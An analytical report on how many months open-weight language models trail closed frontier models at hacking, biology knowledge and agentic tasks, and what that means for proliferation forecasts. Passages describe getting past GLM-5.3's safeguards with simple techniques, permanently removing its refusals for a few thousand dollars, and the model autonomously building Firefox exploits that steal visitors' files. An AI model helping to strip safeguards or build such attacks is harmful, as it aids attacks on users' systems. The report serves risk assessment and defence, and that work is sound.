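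Compression need not do this much damage. Another three-bit version, which Kim made by measuring errors on text the model wrote during agent sessions, solved as many tasks as the original. Versions with about four bits also lost little on Kim's two agentic tests. However, *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which four-bit compression reduced performance by 1% to 3% on tool use and by 10% to 15% on realistic applications.

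CAISI avoided outside hosts by running GLM-5.2 on rented servers, as it had done with V4 Pro. It used an eight-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve the same one to its own users, and it checked the installation by reproducing Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. Kim's three-bit example would have passed a check like this, although eight bits leave far more precision than three. Reproducing one of the developer's agentic scores would be a better check, but CAISI would also need the developer's scaffold. AISI used hosts other than the developers for its July comparison, so undetected faults are more plausible there.

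### What this is worth in months

The open-weight Kimi K3 gained 0.58 in log-odds on Terminal-Bench when run in its own scaffold instead of a neutral one, and the closed Claude Opus 4.5 gained 0.38 on SWE-bench Pro. If these gains are typical, a neutral scaffold lowers an open-weight model's log-odds by roughly 0.2 more than a closed model's.

How many months this represents depends on how fast scores were rising. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 63% for GPT-5 and 81% for GPT-5.5, which was released eight and a half months later. That is a rise of 0.92 in log-odds, so 0.2 corresponds to almost two months. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, log-odds rose by 1.06 from Claude Opus 4.6 in February to GPT-5.5 in April, so 0.2 corresponds to about two weeks.

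The extra lag is about two and a half months for GLM-5.2 on the simulated network and almost three for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on Surge AI's finance tasks. Unfamiliar scaffolds could therefore account for between a fifth and three quarters of this lag. The lower end seems more likely, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about equally well in all three scaffolds that Dan and colleagues tried. Token budgets probably add little, because a much higher limit did not change AISI's matches on short tasks. Hosting faults cannot explain CAISI's results unless its own servers had a fault that appears only in long jobs, but they could have contributed to GLM-5.2's poor result on the simulated network.

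AISI could test these explanations by running GLM-5.2 on AISI's own servers in ZCode, Z.ai's official coding software, and both Opus models in Claude Code. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with each of the three models would cost about $2,200 at July's prices. If GLM-5.2 still stopped around step 11 while Opus 4.6 got further, the scaffold and the host would no longer be plausible reasons for GLM-5.2's longer lag.

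## What the difference does to proliferation estimates

Proliferation, in this setting, means that a dangerous capability becomes available without its developer's control. With AI models this usually happens when someone publishes the weights of a model that has the capability. Forecasters tend to estimate the date with one addition:

arrival date = date a closed model shows the capability + lag.

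A second closed model with the same skill doesn't count as proliferation, because its developer can still monitor customers and ban them. For example, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (May 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier. Defenders lost part of their promised head start, but nobody could download either model.

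Using a lag of seven months instead of four makes the estimated arrival date three months later. Mythos Preview shows how much the rest of the formula matters, because open-weight models have since come close to it on some tests but not on others.

### When the clock starts

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing software. A forecaster could start a proliferation estimate from the announcement, from mid-February, when Cloutier and colleagues assume the model finished training, or from 9 June, when Anthropic released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public with safeguards.

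| Starting date | Plus 4 months | Plus 7 months | Plus 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February, end of training (assumed) | June 2026 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| 7 April, announcement | August 2026 | November 2026 | March 2027 |
| 9 June, general release of Fable 5 | October 2026 | January 2027 | May 2027 |

Epoch AI found an average lag in general capability of four months for early 2026. GLM-5.2 also lagged by four months on AISI's short hacking tasks, but by roughly seven on its long network attack. scaling01's estimate, from July, is that Chinese models would need eleven months to match Mythos Preview. The choice of starting date changes the result by almost four months, more than the difference between the lags on short and long attacks.

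Any of the starting dates can be right if the lag was counted from the same kind of date. AISI counted its four months from one public release to another, so adding them to the end of training gives a date that is too early. It leaves out the weeks when only Anthropic had the model. Mythos Preview never had a general release, which makes its starting date harder to choose. If open-weight developers catch up by querying a closed model and copying its outputs, the count should start when they can access one, which was probably June. If they mostly need to know that something is possible, it should start with the announcement in April.

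Mythos Preview also had two versions. The one AISI tested first completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in two. Shah reported that a newer version completed it in six. According to Epoch AI, the earlier version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking, and people who compared the two models were sometimes talking about different versions of Mythos Preview. An open-weight model could match the first version and still be well behind the second.

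The interval should end at the end of August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai had announced the model two weeks earlier, but it could still refuse customers until the weights were public.

### Past lags and sudden jumps

AISI's figures are backward lags, measured on levels that open-weight models had already reached. Using them to predict when those models will reach a new level assumes that the new level is no harder to copy. That assumption fits Mythos Preview poorly, because Epoch AI judged in June that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. If open-weight models had kept following the old trend four months behind, they would have needed 7 + 4 = 11 months to reach Mythos Preview's level. That gives March 2027, the same date scaling01 reached by a different method.

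In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On some tests, open-weight models repeated those jumps within five months.

### The same model, early and late

What counts as "the capability" is the hardest part of the formula to settle. Mythos Preview was good at finding flaws, but Anthropic was most concerned that it could turn them into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete chain (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). A forecaster who counts finding flaws as the capability will get an earlier date than one who follows Anthropic and waits for complete exploits.

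The table counts from 7 April to the publication of the open-weight model's weights.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Open-weight model | Months after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.9% | GLM-5.2, 91.4% | 2.3 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 3 of 10 | Kimi K3, 1 of 10 | About 3.6 |
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 83.1% | GLM-5.3, 84.5% | 4.7 |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 56 of 410 | GLM-5.3, 50 of 410 | 4.7 |
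| Epoch AI's cyber index | 165 | GLM-5.3, 160 | No match by October |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 80.1% | GLM-5.2, 41.7% | No match by July |

GPQA Diamond gives the earliest date but is the least useful test here, because it is nearly solved. CyberGym may be approaching that point too. Mythos Preview's CyberGym score comes from *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, which also gives 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. In August, Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's figures of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 differ considerably in hacking ability but score within 1.5 points of each other, so similar CyberGym scores are now weak evidence of similar ability.

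The same figures from Z.ai show a large difference in building attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In Z.ai's timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 had finished 105 tasks after two hours and Mythos 5 had finished 181. After six hours the totals were 130 and 247. The extra four hours added 24% to GLM-5.3's total and 36% to Mythos 5's, which is a small sign that the closed model makes better use of extra time.

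How far open-weight models trail on The Last Ones depends on how reliable the attacker has to be. No model had completed the attack before Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached the threshold of a single success in late July, sooner than the usual four-month lag predicts, on one of the longest tasks in use. But it fell far short of the newer Mythos Preview's six successes.

### Two verdicts in September

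Two assessments of GLM-5.3 seem to conflict. On 17 September, CAISI reported that the model was clearly weaker at hacking than the best American models and about four months behind them. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) traces most of the difference to how the evaluators scored the tasks. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each ExploitBench task and gave partial credit, which put GLM-5.3 at 61.1% and the best American model at 100%. Anthropic gave credit only for complete exploits and averaged over all attempts. GLM-5.3 then succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference that chance could easily produce. On a second set of 100 exploitation tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none.

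The evaluators also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. CAISI used the best American models of September, and Anthropic used a model from April. April is four months before August, so the two evaluators still agree on the lag.

The two assessments came out 20 and 32 days after the weights were released. AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 days after that model's weights came out. Anyone who waits for an official finding before preparing will therefore start about a month after the weights are released.

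### What forecasters expected

In mid-2026, published estimates of when proliferation would happen ranged from "already here" to the following spring. On 1 July, Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. A week later, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. Z.ai planned to release an open model rivalling Fable by the end of the year, according to TheNote's summary of an Axios story. scaling01 estimated March 2027 if counting from April, and later if counting from July.

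The four-month lag gave an estimate of 7 August, three weeks before the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The seven-month lag gave 7 November, three days after the release of the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI then found comparable to Mythos 5 on new simulated networks. Each of AISI's two lags therefore gave roughly the right month for the kind of task it was measured on. This is a weak test of the method, because AISI did not run Mythos Preview on the new networks and each lag was tested only once.

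The eleven-month estimate was too long for complete exploits. Z.ai's plan for the end of the year was a more accurate guide to the timing than any calculation. About eight weeks before the year ended, Moonshot AI, rather than Z.ai, released an open model that rivals Mythos 5 at network attacks. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards.

### Matching the lag to the risk

An attacker who wants advice from a model needs correct answers to hard questions, which knowledge tests come closest to measuring. Breaking into a company unaided requires a model that can work for hours without losing track of the task. For AI research, where the worry is that anyone could use a model to build stronger ones, the model would have to do this for days.

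Most real attackers are somewhere between the two. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes criminals managing teams of hacking agents and checking on them "between trips to the coffee machine". These criminals supply the planning that the model lacks. If GLM-5.2 stalls at step 11 of an attack, a skilled operator can get it past the obstacle and let it continue. The lag on long attacks therefore applies mainly to unskilled attackers and to anyone who wants to run more attacks than they can supervise. The shorter lag on short tasks is a better guide for competent criminals.

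There is hardly any direct evidence of how far open-weight models trail on AI research. By May 2026, METR had published no time horizons for that year's leading open-weight models, so forecasters have to use the lag measured on hacking or office work. The risk also depends on more than access to the weights, because experiments need a lot of chips, and export rules can still restrict those after a model is public.

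### Biological knowledge

The lag on knowledge tests matters most in biology, where measurements are also most limited. In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, but fewer than other Chinese models. Standard methods of bypassing refusals often made its answers less detailed.

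CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were accurate, so a fluent but wrong answer would count as detailed. The result shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards were weaker, but not how much biology it knew or how far it trailed closed models.

General science tests give a rough idea of the lag in knowledge. On FrontierScience, which includes biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%, a difference of about two standard errors. On GPQA Diamond, the difference was well within chance. The lag may be short, or the tests may be too easy to reveal a longer one. Ihle found lags of eight to ten months on held-back tests, many of them static, which is a reason not to assume the lag is short.

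For a proper estimate, experts would need to grade how accurately open-weight and older closed models answer unpublished questions. Even then, the estimate would cover only the models' ability to give advice. Helping someone through months of laboratory work, where experiments fail for unclear reasons, is closer to a long agentic task, and good exam results are weak evidence that a model can do it.

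### Safeguards and later training

A lag compares what models can do but leaves out how readily they comply with harmful requests, and open-weight models comply more readily. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on, though the two most effective ones require more control over the model than Anthropic's customers have.

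Permanently removing GLM-5.3's refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost $4,400, according to Vonk. The share of clearly harmful requests the model refused fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, and its answers to science questions got no worse. Anthropic thinks an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Others put modified versions online within days of the model's release. A forecaster should therefore add almost no time to the arrival date for safeguards, and should treat CAISI's biology refusal rates as applying only to the model as published.

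Sometimes people can misuse an open-weight model without removing its safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions in CAISI's tests, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which look like ordinary security work.

Open-weight models can also improve after release. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation tests, although the two differ only in post-training. The company adds that hacking skill "developed faster than we expected". In July, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. A month later, more post-training on the same base model had brought the score close to Mythos Preview's. Someone else with the right practice tasks and enough computing power might have done the same. The skill that Moonshot AI removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore come back in versions that other people train. A better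 scaffold can also raise a released model's performance, and costs far less than training.

A test on release day gives a lower limit on what an open-weight model will be able to do a year later. Closed models also improve, but their developers decide who gets the improved versions.

### Breaking into Firefox for $1,000

The lag also doesn't measure the absolute level of a capability. A model can be five months behind the frontier and still do serious damage. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI that illustrates this.

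Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security fix before users receive it. During this "patch gap", an attacker can study the fix, work out which flaw it repairs, and attack people who don't have it yet. Doing this used to take expertise and a lot of time. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the task, with up to 48 hours to finish and only the information available when each Firefox version came out.

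GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The model diagnosed crashes, abandoned approaches that failed, and chained several stages when the first exploit did not get past the browser's protections.

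Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole research effort against Firefox cost over $100,000, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions, and much of that went to building a realistic offline environment and running preliminary tests. An attacker starting from nothing should expect to pay closer to the higher figure for the first version and closer to the lower one for each later version.

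Six successes out of six do not make such attacks nearly certain to work. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw, so the six successes were not independent. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so the next version should be harder to attack. The researchers also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and none succeeded.

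Expert help also changes the estimates. Vonk reports that one of Anthropic's researchers used a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to turn a known Chrome bug into a working exploit chain. It took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Starting from a known bug is much easier than attacking a current release, but the price shows that an expert now needs little money to build a working attack.

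These results would be just as serious if closed models had been a year ahead instead of four or five months. The lag predicts when open-weight models will reach a given level of capability, but whether that level is dangerous depends on the browser, its users and how quickly they get updates.

### Time for defenders

On a hopeful reading, a long agentic lag gives defenders warning of the worst attacks. AISI calls the gap a "preparation time", in which people with access to the best closed models can act before everyone has similar ones. In the clearest example, Project Glasswing's members had 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai, by comparison, gave its security partners two weeks.

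A few extra months can decide whether an organisation prepares in time. Suppose it needs one month to get access to a strong model, two to search its software, and two more to repair the flaws and distribute the repairs. That takes five months in all, so it finishes two months early if open-weight models lag by seven months, but a month late if they lag by four.

One reason not to rely on this lag is that it can disappear quickly. Kimi K3 built no complete exploits in July, but in August Z.ai announced a model that was close to Mythos Preview at building them. A defender who had read only the July results would have felt safe for too long. AISI has warned that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and The Decoder repeated that warning when Kimi K3 did badly.

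Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, because any left unrepaired will still be there when the open-weight model arrives. The Firefox experiment shows that even a repaired flaw is exposed until users receive the update. Publishing more fixes gives attackers more clues. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but the researchers think that may still be too slow.

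Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, reports Lambert's observation that by 6 October, five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence, but five weeks is a short time, and investigators can seldom tell which model an attacker ran on private servers.

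Open release also helps defenders, so an arrival date is partly good news. Glasswing covered selected organisations, and a small hospital or a volunteer software project gets a comparable tool only when someone publishes the weights. According to a WIRED article reproduced by TraeAI, Z.ai launched a service that scans code for vulnerabilities alongside GLM-5.3, and the model could give companies a cheaper way to check their own systems. AISI lists other benefits, including private hosting, a stable base that no provider can change or withdraw, and safety research that needs access to weights. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology" and makes it safer in the end.

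Lawfare expects that everyone will be able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It considers it hopeless to keep such models from bad actors, and wants governments to concentrate on securing their systems. Running such a model on a desktop is still some way off, since GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. But most of what Lawfare recommends, such as faster updates, is worth doing whether the lag is four months or eleven. A longer lag is most useful to those who spend the extra time on this work, and it does harm if they treat it as a reason to wait.

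### Stating the estimate as a range

A single date for when open-weight models "reach the frontier" hides all of these choices. A better estimate gives a range for each capability and specifies the test and success rate that would count. The table does this for a hypothetical closed model whose public release on 1 January 2027 is the first to show four capabilities.

| Capability | Basis for the lag | Lag in months | Weights available in 2027 |
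|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers to expert biology questions | Four months in general capability, eight to ten on held-back tests | 4 to 10 | May to November |
| Complete exploits for known flaws | 4.7 months for GLM-5.3, up to seven on Epoch AI's cyber index | 4 to 7 | May to August |
| Unaided attack on a company network | 4.9 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, seven for GLM-5.2, at most eight for GLM-5.3 | 5 to 8 | June to September |
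| AI research lasting days | Borrowed from hacking and general capability | 4 to 11 | May to December |

The range for the network attack starts a month later than the range for exploits, which is about as much difference as the evidence supports. The ranges for biology and AI research are wide because nobody has measured those lags well. All four ranges are based on a handful of models, so a careful forecaster would give each perhaps a 70% chance of containing the true date. A developer that trains specifically for one skill could reach it before the early date, and a chip shortage could delay it past the late one.

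The range should change as time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the network attack arrives within five months, 40% that it takes five to eight, and 20% that it takes longer. If five months pass without a model that can carry out the attack, the last two chances rise to 67% and 33%, and the expected date moves later.

The full forecast for the network attack might read: "There is a 70% chance that, between June and September 2027, someone will publish the weights of a model that completes this network in at least five of ten attempts, without human help and with 200 million tokens per attempt." A forecaster who worries about skilled criminals would write a second version that allows an hour of human help and has an earlier date range.
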